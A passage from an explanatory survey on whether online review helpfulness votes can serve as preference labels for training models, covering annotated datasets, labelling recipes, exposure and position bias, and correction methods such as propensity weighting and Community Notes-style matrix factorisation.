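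### Datasets that replace votes

Other researchers have abandoned votes and collected their own labels. Their datasets offer an alternative standard but don't show whether the votes were wrong.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ViMRHP*, labelled about 46,000 reviews from Shopee's Vietnamese shopping site. They wanted to avoid votes partly because many reviews never receive any. The language model GPT-4o-mini first scored each review from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and three students then checked and corrected the scores. The final label is

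helpfulness score = (key aspects + buying advice + usefulness of the photographs) / 3

Such a formula is consistent, but it builds in the researchers' opinion of what makes a review helpful. A review that mentions four features of a product gets full marks for key aspects, however little it says about each. A review without useful photographs can't score more than (5 + 5 + 1) / 3, or 3.67, even if its text gets full marks. The students who checked the model's scores changed about half of them.

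*End-to-End Assessment of Product Review Helpfulness Using Subjective and Objective Information* (Nakajima, Ptaszynski and Masui, 2026) presents a dataset that relies more on personal judgment. It has 1,200 reviews from the Japanese shopping site Rakuten and 192 from Amazon Japan. For the main set of 1,000 Rakuten reviews, 20 crowd workers decided whether each review would help with a purchase and ticked which of six features it had. All 263 reviews with one particular combination of five features were labelled helpful. They gave reasons for their opinions, kept to the product, matched their star ratings, contained enough information and showed signs that the reviewer had used the product. Of the 276 reviews that lacked only the "enough information" feature, 71% were labelled helpful. The same people judged helpfulness and ticked the features, so some of this link may come from workers trying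 to be consistent.

The researchers could easily have compared the labels with votes, since they began with 10,000 Rakuten reviews that had at least two votes and 10,000 that had none. But they used the votes only to draw this sample. They then kept the 1,000 reviews with the best combination of length and varied vocabulary, so the labels describe unusually informative reviews.

### How far to trust the judges

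A disagreement between votes and judges is evidence against the votes only if the judges are reliable. The table shows how well the judges agreed with each other. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

| Study | Judges | Guidance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two hired annotators | Detailed definitions of four grades | 0.81 |
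| Tsur and Rappoport | Three evaluators per batch | A short, general definition | 0.56 to 0.69, depending on how close the ranks must be |
| Nakajima and colleagues | Two crowd workers per review | Their own judgment and a list of six features | 0.57 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three students | Three scales from 1 to 5 | 0.45 |

The most detailed definitions produced the highest agreement, though the tasks differ too much for an exact ranking. Annotators can agree by following the same rule even if it doesn't reflect what shoppers want. Detailed rules don't guarantee agreement either. The Vietnamese students' kappa for the usefulness of photographs was only 0.21.

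When there are few judges, their inconsistency lowers the measured agreement between their judgments and the votes. Gamzu and colleagues showed this effect with a fixed set of model predictions, whose correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.52 with one rating per sentence to 0.84 with the average of thirty. Comparisons of votes with two or three judges per review probably understate the agreement for the same reason. But this can't explain why Liu and colleagues' extra judges split 85 to 15 against the votes, because random inconsistency would have pushed the split towards 50 to 50.

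The judges also weren't shopping, which Tsur and Rappoport call the "motivation issue". A shopper may value an otherwise poor review because it supplies the one fact they were missing, while an annotator who has no interest in the product and knows nothing about it will tend to prefer a complete overview. Some Amazon voters may not have been shopping either, but many presumably were.

Each of Liu and colleagues' annotators also graded nearly 5,000 reviews. Tsur and Rappoport argue that after a few dozen, it is hard to judge a new review on its own merits because the reader already knows so much about the product. To avoid this, they gave each of their evaluators only six reviews of a book.

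Annotators may also have little reason to be careful. Nguyen and colleagues paid each student $50. If the students split the reviews equally and spent the reported 20 to 40 seconds on each, they would each have worked 85 to 170 hours, for roughly 30 to 60 cents an hour.

Nakayama (2017), in *Exploratory Study on the Stability of Consumer Rationality in Judging Online Reviews*, ran survey experiments with 217 consumers and concluded that people often misjudge reviews because they have no settled criteria for them. The consumers typically underestimated the reviews' value. This assumes that a review has a true value, but the same review may be valuable to one reader and worthless to another.

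### When readers want different things

Even if votes agreed perfectly with the average reader, they wouldn't be a good guide for everyone. Gamzu and colleagues give the example of a review sentence that praises a Harry Potter book for getting a child to love reading. The sentence may help a parent but is no use to adults who want the book for themselves.

Suppose 70% of the people reading a book's reviews are adults buying for themselves and 30% are parents buying for a child. Review A discusses the plot and style, and review B discusses whether the book suits children.

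| | Adults who find it helpful | Parents who find it helpful | All readers who find it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Review B | 10% | 90% | 34% |

Suppose that everyone reads both reviews and votes honestly. The helpfulness ratios would be 66% and 34%, which would match the average judgment of the wider readership. But the review with the higher ratio would still be the worse one for about a third of readers.

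The error gets worse when a site uses the average to fill a page. If there are several reviews like A, sorting by ratio puts all of them above B. If the site displays two reviews, and a reader's chance of finding one helpful doesn't depend on whether they find the other helpful, then with two reviews like A, 99% of adults but only 19% of parents would find at least one helpful, or 75% of readers overall. With A and B together, 91% of each group would, even though B has the lower ratio.

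Replacing the voters with annotators doesn't solve this. If judges are a random sample of these readers and each prefers the review written for their own needs, two judges will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though neither has made a mistake. A researcher might blame the disagreement on carelessness and use a majority vote. The majority prefers A 78% of the time with three judges, and almost always with a large enough panel. Adding judges makes the average more reliable, but it also makes the label less likely to reflect the parents' preference.

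The same loss occurs when a reward model combines both groups' preferences into a single score. A more accurate label would state the reader's purpose, as in "A is better than B for an adult buying for themselves". Annotators could provide that purpose if researchers told them whom to imagine or asked what they would want from a review. Helpful votes lack this information because the button doesn't record why voters are reading.

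## How vote totals are turned into preference labels

To train or test a language model on votes, researchers have to convert them into labels, such as "helpful", a score from 0 to 4, or "A is better than B". There is no standard way to do this, and two methods can label the same pair of reviews in opposite ways. Some researchers discard reviews with no votes, while others count them as unhelpful.

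### Ratios and cut-offs

Where a site recorded both yes and no votes, researchers often use the helpfulness ratio. They usually set a minimum number of votes so that a single click can't produce a ratio of 0% or 100%, but this discards most of the data. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pre-trained Language Models in Predicting the Helpfulness* started with about 17.9 million Amazon reviews in four categories and kept the 883,412, or 5%, that had more than ten votes. It kept 9% of film reviews and 1.6% of mobile phone reviews.

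Other researchers use the ratio to sort reviews into two classes. *Review Helpfulness Assessment based on Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) dropped Amazon reviews with fewer than six votes and labelled the rest helpful if the ratio was above 0.5. Most of the remaining reviews were labelled helpful, so the researchers deleted helpful ones at random until the two classes were the same size.

*Information Types in Product Reviews* uses a stricter rule. A helpful review needed at least nine helpful votes and no unhelpful ones, and an unhelpful review needed at least three unhelpful votes and no helpful ones. This left 458 helpful and 486 unhelpful reviews. The researchers wanted about 500 of each, so they probably chose the thresholds more to reach that target than to fit a theory of helpfulness. The rule also removes every review that voters disagreed about, which should make the two classes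 unusually easy to tell apart.

The lowest possible cut-off labels a review helpful if it has at least one vote. Kung and colleagues used this cut-off for Amazon beauty reviews, and *Which Features Matter Most?* (Kirani, Anggrainingsih and Saptono, 2025) applied it to likes on Google Maps reviews of an Indonesian zoo. An earlier study of Yelp compared reviews with no votes to reviews with four or more. In all three studies, a review that nobody saw counts as unhelpful.

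*Negative Confidence-Aware Weakly Supervised Binary Classification for Effective Review Helpfulness Classification* (2020) instead treats reviews without votes as unlabelled. Its method gives a lack of votes more weight against an old review than against a new one, though an old review may also have had few readers.

### The Amazon-MRHP and Lazada-MRHP labels

*Multi-perspective Coherent Reasoning for Helpfulness Prediction of Multimodal Reviews* (Liu, Hai and colleagues, 2021) introduced two datasets for multimodal review helpfulness prediction (MRHP), which means predicting helpfulness from photographs as well as text. Other researchers have since used them as benchmarks. Amazon-MRHP has about 1.4 million reviews from 2016 to 2018. Lazada-MRHP has about 287,000 Indonesian-language reviews from 2018 and 2019, taken from Lazada, a shopping site popular in Southeast Asia.

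The researchers removed reviews with no votes because they didn't know what readers thought of them. They gave each remaining review a level:

level = log₂(helpful votes), rounded down, with a maximum of 4

One vote gives level 0, 2 or 3 votes give level 1, 4 to 7 give level 2, 8 to 15 give level 3, and 16 or more give level 4. In *On the Role of Reviewer Expertise in Temporal Review Helpfulness Prediction*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2023) used the same ranges for TripAdvisor but numbered the levels 1 to 5. They dropped reviews without votes, which cut their data from 225,664 reviews to 161,541.

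A logarithmic scale makes sense because a gap of four votes means more between 1 and 5 than between 101 and 105. But the bins give a review with 16 votes the same label as one with 1,000, and a higher label than one with 15. The lowest level consists of reviews that exactly one person marked helpful, so reviews that readers saw and found useless are missing unless somebody else marked them helpful.

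To train a model, the researchers pair reviews of the same product that have different levels. The model gives each review a score, and training tries to reduce this penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 − score of the higher-level review + score of the lower-level review)

The penalty is zero once the higher-level review leads by at least one point. The formula does not depend on the size of the gap in votes, so a pair with two votes against one counts as much as a pair with 500 against one.

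Some of the labels are reasonable. *Adaptive Contrastive Learning on Multimodal Transformer for Review Helpfulness Predictions* (Nguyen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reviews of a steel stockpot as an example. The level 4 review explains why canning tomatoes requires a non-reactive pot and reports that this one still looked new after almost a year. The level 1 review gives the date of the order and calls it a waste of time and money.

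Other labels are harder to interpret. In one Lazada example, a two-sentence review thanking the seller for some pans is labeled level 2, while a review that mentions a scratched pan and expensive postage is labeled level 0. Liu, Hai and colleagues explain the difference by the photographs, which were informative in the first review and irrelevant in the second. But the second review may also have had fewer readers.

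Hassan, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an intelligent review helpfulness estimation*, tried to allow for age and popularity in about 40,000 reviews from Apartments.com. They dropped reviews less than 75 days old and compared each remaining review with the most-voted review of the same property. If the review is older than the most-voted one, its score is its vote total divided by the most-voted review's total. If it is newer, the calculation uses votes per day instead of total votes, and the score is capped at 1. For example, if the most-voted review has 20 votes after 400 days, a review with four votes after 100 days scores 0.8, whereas total votes would give 0.2. A clustering algorithm then splits the scores into a high group, labelled helpful, and a low group.

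Dividing a review's votes by those of the most-voted review of the same property removes the effect of the property's popularity. It also gives the most-voted review a perfect score even if it has only one vote. The median review labelled helpful rated the property about 2.6 stars below its average, while the median for other reviews was 0.1 stars above. Tenants may well find complaints most useful, but complaints also attracted extra votes on Amazon, so these labels could partly reflect how much attention a review got rather than how useful it was.

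The table compares several labeling methods on the two invented reviews from the beginning, A with 10,000 readers and B with 500, and on a review with no votes.

| Recipe | Review A (120 yes, 80 no) | Review B (18 yes, 2 no) | Review with no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, more than 10 votes | 0.60 | 0.90 | Dropped |
| Ratio above 0.5, at least 6 votes | Helpful | Helpful | Dropped |
| At least 9 helpful votes and no unhelpful ones, or at least 3 unhelpful and no helpful ones | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
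| At least one helpful vote | Helpful | Helpful | Unhelpful |
| MRHP levels | 4 | 4 | Dropped |
| Larger total wins | Beats B | Loses to A | Loses to both |

The MRHP levels make A and B a tie, and none of the recipes uses the number of readers.

### How exposure gets into the score

The Bradley–Terry model shows how much damage this omission can do. Let E be a review's exposure and q the chance that a reader casts a helpful vote for it, so that votes arrive in proportion to E × q. If every vote for A or B counts as a win for that review over the other, then

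chance that a vote goes to A = E_A q_A / (E_A q_A + E_B q_B)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first text wins. The odds here are E_A q_A to E_B q_B, so

score of A − score of B = log(q_A / q_B) + log(E_A / E_B)

The first term depends on how readers react, and the second depends only on exposure. In the example, 2% of A's readers vote and 60% of those votes are yes, so q is 1.2%. For B, q is 4% × 90%, or 3.6%. The first term is log(1/3), or −1.10, and the second is log(20), or 3.00. A's score is therefore 1.90 higher, and the model gives A a 0.87 probability of being preferred, even though a reader of B is three times as likely to cast a helpful vote. If both reviews had the same number of readers, the probability would be 0.25.

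Researchers usually give each pair a single label, which makes the error from unequal exposure larger. Suppose two reviews are equally good but one has 50% more readers, so we expect it to get 15 votes and the other 10. Counting each vote as a win gives the first review 60% of the wins, but labeling the pair by the larger total makes it the winner about 86% of the time, excluding ties. On a product with ten times as many visitors, it wins almost every time. Labels from popular products therefore look the most reliable, even when they reflect only a difference in exposure.

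A model that reads only the text isn't given the number of readers a review had, but it can learn to predict that number. Differences in exposure that are unrelated to the text tend to average out over many pairs. Differences that the text predicts become part of the score. If long reviews reach three times as many readers as short ones, training adds log(3), or about 1.1 points, to the score of a long review. It would add the same amount if each reader were instead three times as likely to vote for a long review. Other features of the text could also predict exposure. The word "pre-ordered" suggests an early review, and an angry tone suggests a low rating, which could put the review in Amazon's panel for critical reviews.

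*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains why collecting more data of the same kind may not help. If two features of a text always occur together, a model can't separate their effects, and if they usually occur together, it needs a great deal of data to do so. The paper also warns of a problem when people choose what they judge. Medical experts, for example, ask an AI assistant more specialised questions than other users do, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more. The preference for jargon then reflects who was asking. Readers of reviews also choose which ones to open, so q describes the readers of one review, who may differ from the readers of another.

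*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends sensitivity analysis for preference data, which means calculating how strong a hidden bias would have to be to change the conclusion. This is easy to do for votes. A has 6.7 times as many helpful votes as B, so A has the higher q only if it had less than 6.7 times as many readers. Hogg and Lerman found a fivefold difference in attention between the top and the middle of a list. A difference that large could turn three votes into 15 and move a review from MRHP level 1 to level 3.

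q is the chance that a reader votes multiplied by the chance that the vote is yes, so it would not measure approval alone even if the effect of exposure were removed. B has an advantage of 1.10 points, of which log(4%/2%), or 0.69, comes from its readers being more likely to vote, and log(90%/60%), or 0.41, comes from their votes being more likely to be yes. A provocative review that gets votes from 8% of its readers, half of them yes, has a q of 4%, which is higher than B's 3.6%.

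### Labels from a handful of votes

Chance also affects the labels. A review with three helpful votes out of three has a ratio of 100%, and one with 90 out of 100 has a ratio of 90%, but there is much stronger evidence that the second is helpful. A review that 70% of voters would mark as helpful gets three helpful votes out of three about a third of the time.

Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends ranking items by the lower end of a confidence interval that Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. For an observed ratio p from n votes, it is

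lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The lower bound is 0.44 for three out of three and 0.83 for 90 out of 100, so the second review now ranks higher. It also keeps B ahead of A.

Ranking by the lower bound is a cautious way to sort a page, but it brings some of the exposure error back into the labels. Reviews with 9 yes votes out of 10, 90 out of 100 and 900 out of 1,000 have the same ratio, but their lower bounds are 0.60, 0.83 and 0.88. The review with the most voters ranks first, and it may have the most voters because it was at the top of the page. Miller also suggests dividing positive votes by page views, since a reader who declines to vote provides some information. That would estimate q directly, but outside researchers rarely have view counts.

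Requiring a minimum number of votes reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose 90% of voters would approve of one review and 75% of another, and each gets 11 votes, the fewest that a "more than ten" rule allows. The worse review has the higher ratio about 10% of the time, and the two tie about 15% of the time.

The lower MRHP levels are noisier because a single vote separates level 0 from level 1. If votes arrive independently, two reviews that would each get two votes on average end up at different levels about 60% of the time, given that both get at least one. One review is then labeled as better, though the difference is entirely due to luck.

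### Predicting votes without the text

If vote totals partly reflect exposure, a model that predicts them from a review's text should do better when it is also given facts about the review's history. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this by training a language model to predict which of the five vote ranges a TripAdvisor review fell into. They then added the review's age and the reviewer's average number of helpful votes per review as inputs.

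| Information used | Correct range | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 62.9% | 0.446 |
| Text and reviewer's average votes | 63.4% | 0.437 |
| Text and review's age | 63.9% | 0.421 |
| All three | 65.2% | 0.393 |

The gains are modest. Knowing a review's age probably helps because older reviews have had more time to be seen. Age doesn't make a review more useful, and on a travel site it often makes one less useful. The reviewer's average is harder to interpret, because good writers and writers with many followers would both score highly. As in Kung and colleagues' study, the average also seems to include the votes that the model has to predict.

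Kung and colleagues found weak correlations of the same kind in Amazon beauty reviews. The number of helpful votes correlated at 0.27 with the reviewer's average, 0.11 with the number of photographs and −0.14 with the date, so newer reviews tended to have fewer votes. Their measures of the text's tone were less strongly related to votes, but these measures were crude and left out most of a review's content.

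For the 6,042 reviews of the Indonesian zoo, models that used only facts such as length, star rating, age and number of photographs did better than models that used the text. Kirani and colleagues compared them by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on helpful and unhelpful reviews. The best model without the text scored 0.72, and a language model trained on Indonesian scored 0.64. Adding the text to the other facts didn't improve on the best score. The best model was right 83% of the time, but about 80% of the reviews had no likes, so calling every review unhelpful would have been almost as accurate.

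The text may still matter despite these results. Length and star rating are partly visible in it, and slang and spelling mistakes made the zoo reviews hard for the models to process. Among long reviews, 41% had at least one like, compared with 9% of short ones. Among one-star reviews, 47% had at least one, compared with 14% of five-star ones. Readers may have liked long and one-star reviews because they valued the detail and warnings, or only because they noticed them.

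Text seems to predict the helpfulness ratio fairly well. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pre-trained Language Models in Predicting the Helpfulness*, the model was tested on products it hadn't seen in training, and its predictions from text alone correlated with the true ratio at 0.77 for films and 0.57 for beauty products. Adding star rating and length raised these correlations only to 0.79 and 0.59. One would expect such small gains if the ratio removes most of the effect of exposure, but the researchers didn't test whether a review's age or its writer's record would have helped more.

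Models trained on vote labels can also get worse over time. Kirani and colleagues first tested their best model on randomly chosen reviews, then trained it on earlier years and tested it on the following year. Macro F1 fell from 0.7214 to 0.6633, a relative drop of 8.06%, while accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.0%. In another test that kept the reviews in date order, macro F1 fell by 6.4%. They attribute the decline to changes in slang, in how often people posted photographs, and in what people wrote about, which changed partly because the zoo had been renovated and renamed.

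The tests can't separate these causes from two simpler ones. Models trained only on the early years had fewer reviews to learn from, and the newest reviews had had little time to collect likes. Kirani and colleagues ended their data on the day of the latest review with a like, so a review posted that day could count as unhelpful until one person liked it. Age can bias comparisons between two texts in the same way, which is why the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, built from Reddit comments, accounts for which comment was posted first.

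## Ways to correct votes for bias

The methods for correcting biased votes differ mainly in the data they need. A researcher with only final vote totals can do very little with any of them, while someone inside the company can do much more because they can see what each visitor read and can change the page.

### Modelling each vote in turn

Lee and colleagues designed the Chinese Voting Process to recover a review's quality from the order in which its votes arrived. It is named after the Chinese restaurant process, a standard model of cumulative advantage in which each new customer tends to join the table with the most people.

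The model splits each vote into two steps. The voter picks a review, with a chance that falls with the review's rank on the page, and then says yes or no:

log-odds of a yes = quality + a × yes share so far + b × no share so far + c × relative length

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The computer estimates a and b once for the whole site, c once per product, and a quality for each review. Suppose a is 1 and b is −1. A review of average quality and length would then get a yes from the next voter 65% of the time if 80% of its votes so far were yes, and 35% of the time if 20% were. A yes is therefore better evidence of quality when most of the review's earlier votes are no.

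In the paper's small worked example, though, the order of the votes makes almost no difference. A review with three yeses followed by three noes gets a quality of −0.175, and one whose six votes alternate, starting with a yes, gets −0.166. Both are negative mainly because the method excludes the first vote, leaving two yeses and three noes. With real data, a and b come from all the votes on the site, so the order can matter more.

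Lee and colleagues fitted the model to 82 Stack Exchange forums and to daily snapshots of 363 Amazon products from October 2012 to March 2013. Over the first 50 votes on Amazon, their rank-based picking step assigned about 40% more probability to what happened next than the Chinese restaurant process did. The gain averaged about 11% across the dozen major communities listed in the paper, and there was no clear gain after 50 votes.

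Amazon's voters were the most drawn to highly ranked reviews and the most willing to contradict the majority. Earlier votes also did little to predict whether the next vote would be a yes. Adding them to a model that already included review quality and length cut the average prediction error on Amazon only from 0.243 to 0.240.

The researchers tested the quality estimates against the comments people left under reviews and answers. They used a program to score how positive the comments were, then compared how closely these scores followed estimated quality and display rank. Averaged over the communities, the scatter around the trend was less than half as large for quality as for rank. The difference was smaller on Amazon, where the scatter was 0.016 for quality and 0.023 for rank. This is a weak test, because a positive comment may only mean that the commenter agrees with the review, and commenters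 could see the votes. Asking outside readers which reviews were better would have been more convincing.

The computer fits the picking step separately from the other step, so a review's rank never enters its quality estimate. The estimate is in effect a helpfulness ratio corrected for herding and length. It does not correct for people who vote to move a review up or down the page, although *Was this review helpful to you?* found signs of such voting in the same Amazon data. The method also needs "no" votes and a full voting history, and recent public collections of Amazon reviews have neither.

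A history of votes can be useful even without "no" votes. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) defined an article's quality as the relative number of votes it would get if a site showed every article, without bias, to the same number of people. Stoddard estimated quality from the votes articles received over time and found that popularity on Reddit and Hacker News reflected it better than expected.

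### Weighting votes by exposure

Search engines have the same problem with clicks, since more people see the results at the top. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the estimated chance that the user saw the result. For reviews, this becomes

corrected votes = helpful votes / chance that a visitor saw the review

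Expected votes are proportional to exposure, so dividing a review's votes by its exposure gives the votes we would expect if every visitor had read it. The table applies this to three invented reviews on a page with 1,000 visitors. The last row gives the standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the corrected figure.

| | Top of the list | Tenth place | Last page |
|---|---|---|---|
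| Chance that a visitor sees it | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Helpful votes | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| Weight of each vote | 1.25 | 10 | 100 |
| Corrected votes | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Typical error | 8 | 28 | 100 |

The correction reverses the order, which is reasonable for the tenth-place review. But the last-page review ranks first because of a single vote. Even if 10% of its readers would vote for it, as the corrected figure implies, it would get no votes 37% of the time, for a corrected total of zero, and two or more votes 26% of the time, for a corrected total of at least 200.

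A common remedy is clipping, which raises any chance below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of 5%, no vote counts as more than 20 votes, so the last-page review drops to 20 corrected votes. This makes the estimate steadier but too low on average.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, weighted training did worse than ordinary training when there were few clicks, and clipping helped. With more clicks, weighted training approached the results of training on a complete set of human ratings, while ordinary training hardly improved. Overestimating a small chance of being seen did little harm, but underestimating it could make the results worse. For example, if a researcher puts the tenth-place review's chance at 5% instead of 10%, its corrected total doubles to 160.

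A review's rank also changes over time. One that spent a month at the top and a year on the fifth page collected its votes at very different levels of exposure, so the calculation needs its rank at the time of each vote. Weighting can't help a review that no visitor could have seen, and it doesn't remove the influence of a displayed vote total on people who read the review.

### Showing reviews in random order

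Ordinary logs alone aren't enough to measure how much attention each position gets, because a site tries to put its best reviews at the top, and their extra votes may reflect their quality. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) compares several statistical methods for separating the effects of position and quality. Moving reviews to different positions is a more direct solution.

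Joachims and colleagues measured the exposure of each place in the results of a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a random place among the first 21. If the same article gets clicks from 20% of users at the top and 4% in tenth place, for example, tenth place has a fifth of the top's exposure. They found that the least visible place had about 12% of the top's exposure. They used these figures to train a new ranking system on 21 days of clicks, and it beat the site's hand-tuned system in a live test.

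*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports similar success at an online marketplace. After randomising results, the marketplace's developers replaced their ranking model with one that used corrected inputs, and later with one that also used inverse propensity weighting.

Random order is much better for measuring the effect of position than for judging individual reviews. Suppose a product has 100 reviews and 10,000 visitors a month, and the site shuffles the reviews for 5% of them. If each of these 500 people reads five reviews and votes for 3% of what they read, the average review gets 25 readers and less than one vote. Over 1,000 such products, the shuffled pages would produce about 75,000 votes a month, plenty to estimate how exposure decreases down the page.

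Reordering reviews means that some shoppers see poor ones first. Swapping one pair at a time causes less of this than shuffling the whole list, and the site needs to do it for only a small share of visitors.

A shop that lists its newest reviews first may lose no revenue by showing them in random order instead. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) proves, in a mathematical model, that random order earns the most revenue among a class of ordering rules that ignore star ratings and exact posting times. When the newest review is shown first, a negative one discourages buyers, so the next review takes longer to arrive and the negative one stays on top for longer. But the proof doesn't cover sorting by votes, and the order that earns a shop the most revenue isn't necessarily best for readers.

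Shuffling alone does not remove social influence. The site also has to hide the vote totals, as Hogg and Lerman did in their control condition.

### Reweighting the voters

These methods don't change who votes. Pollsters have a similar problem when some groups rarely answer surveys, and they give the people who do answer from those groups more weight:

weight of a voter = group's share of readers / group's share of voters

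In the earlier example of a book's reviews, 70% of readers were adults buying for themselves and 30% were parents. Suppose that parents cast only 10 of every 100 votes. Review A, about the plot, would have a helpfulness ratio of 82%, and review B, about whether the book suits children, would have 18%. Giving each adult's vote a weight of 0.78 and each parent's a weight of 3 changes the ratios to 66% and 34%, the correct figures for the whole readership. But because ten parents now account for 30% of the total weight, the 100 weighted votes give an estimate only about as precise as 69 unweighted ones would.

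Reweighting can't represent parents if none of them vote. It also assumes that parents who vote are like parents who don't, which is doubtful when most votes come from enthusiasts. And the site has to know each voter's group and the make-up of its readership.

Weights can also limit the influence of the most active voters, for example by giving each person the same total weight however often they vote. The problem also occurs outside restaurant reviews. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors cast a disproportionate share of the ratings in Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, and were more politically polarised than the rest.

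Another approach is to compare texts using only ratings from people who judged all of them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) did this for the notes on 663 of the 1,597 posts it studied, and found that these shared raters resembled the rest in leniency and political leaning. For product reviews, a reader who saw two reviews and voted for only one would come close to comparing them directly. Finding such readers requires logs of what each person read, because a list of yes votes doesn't show which reviews a person read but didn't vote for.

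Community Notes also partly addresses self-selection. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X occasionally shows users notes at random and marks the resulting ratings in its public data. A shop could similarly ask randomly chosen visitors about a randomly chosen review. Many would ignore the question, but the shop could count how many did.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

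Community Notes uses a different test from most voting systems. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe how it works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone. It uses matrix factorisation, which summarises a huge, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note:

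predicted rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

These names mostly follow *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Ratings are 1, 0.5 or 0. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, so the last term is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when on opposite sides.

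The computer finds the values that best reproduce the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so the model attributes praise to a shared viewpoint where it can. The table shows the results for three invented notes, assuming a general mood of 0.25, many equally friendly raters, and viewpoints of +0.7 on one side and −0.7 on the other.

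| | Average rating from the + side | Average rating from the − side | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides like it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Only one side likes it | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Only one side has rated it | 0.70 | No ratings | 0.46 | 0.13 |

A note appears only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, so only the first one qualifies. Praise from one side has little effect until the other side has also rated the note.

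Wojcik and colleagues tested the system on Twitter users who weren't contributors, a check that helpful votes rarely get. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen because at least 84% of raters had found them helpful. Both parties also found the matrix factorisation notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. These results probably overstate the method's benefit, since the researchers used the same survey to choose it. In a new survey in April 2022, which included notes with somewhat lower scores, the reduction was 26%.

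The original system also left out raters whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter and another for people who had written poor notes together removed about half of the raters. The filters protect against careless and malicious voting, but they also remove people who honestly disagree with the consensus.

The score doesn't remove the effect of exposure either. Laprevotte shows that the penalty acts like about nine extra ratings of zero:

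helpfulness score = average rating above expectation × ratings / (ratings + 9)

A note whose ratings average 0.6 above expectation needs 18 ratings to reach a score of 0.40, and one whose ratings average 0.5 above needs 36. Laprevotte estimates that a third of the about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main model's other conditions had a high enough average but too few ratings. A favourable rating that is less than 0.40 above expectation can lower a note's score.

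### Whether shoppers divide in a similar way

The method needs a division among raters that holds across many items, such as the political one on X. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Raters' positions on this second division, learned from notes on other subjects, helped to predict how they rated notes about Covid and about Ukraine.

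The best evidence that shoppers are divided comes from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, who found that for divisive books, reviews with ratings well above or below the average were voted more helpful than those in between. This suggests that each of these books has two groups of voters, but the groups may differ from book to book. People who agree about a thriller may disagree about a cookbook or a pair of headphones. A shop could check whether the groups stay the same by running the test that Andreou and Sirivianos used, learning voters' positions from some product categories and predicting their votes in others. A lasting division seems most likely for political books or rival game franchises.

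If there is no lasting division among voters, the estimated viewpoints are close to zero, and the score becomes an average adjusted for how readily each voter votes yes. That would still be useful, because a yes from a voter who says yes to everything would count for less.

Either version needs much more informative data than most shops have. In Birdwatch's early data, 58% of ratings were "helpful", so there was plenty of disagreement to learn from. But on the restaurant site that Yu and colleagues studied, more than 99% of votes were helpful. *Context-Aware Review Helpfulness Rating Prediction*, by Tang, Gao and colleagues, also describes individual users' helpfulness ratings as very sparse, so a typical voter may have rated too few reviews for the model to place them.

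Broad agreement may also be the wrong goal for a shop. Neither of the book reviews in the parents example would score well, although each is very useful to the people it suits. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) argues that Community Notes has a similar weakness. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, X published 27% of notes about scams but 7% of those about immigration. A shop that rewarded broad agreement would similarly tend to favour reviews that state what everyone accepts over reviews that discuss what buyers disagree about.

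### Which biases each kind of data can correct

A site needs only detailed logs to correct for a product's traffic, a review's age and the dominance of a few voters, because it can record all of these directly. If it also records which reviews appeared on each visitor's screen, it can correct for exposure without having to estimate exposure from the review's position. Heckman's method gives a rougher correction for reviews that have no votes.

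Measuring how position, displayed totals and reviewers' badges affect readers' judgments calls for an experiment. Dev and colleagues found that ordinary regression understated the effect of a gold badge on Stack Exchange by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, compared with their instrumental-variable estimates. A site can measure a badge's effect by showing the same review with and without it. Showing reviews in random order with totals hidden should also discourage votes meant to correct a review's rank, since the rank would be meaningless. A site can learn what non-voters think only by asking them.

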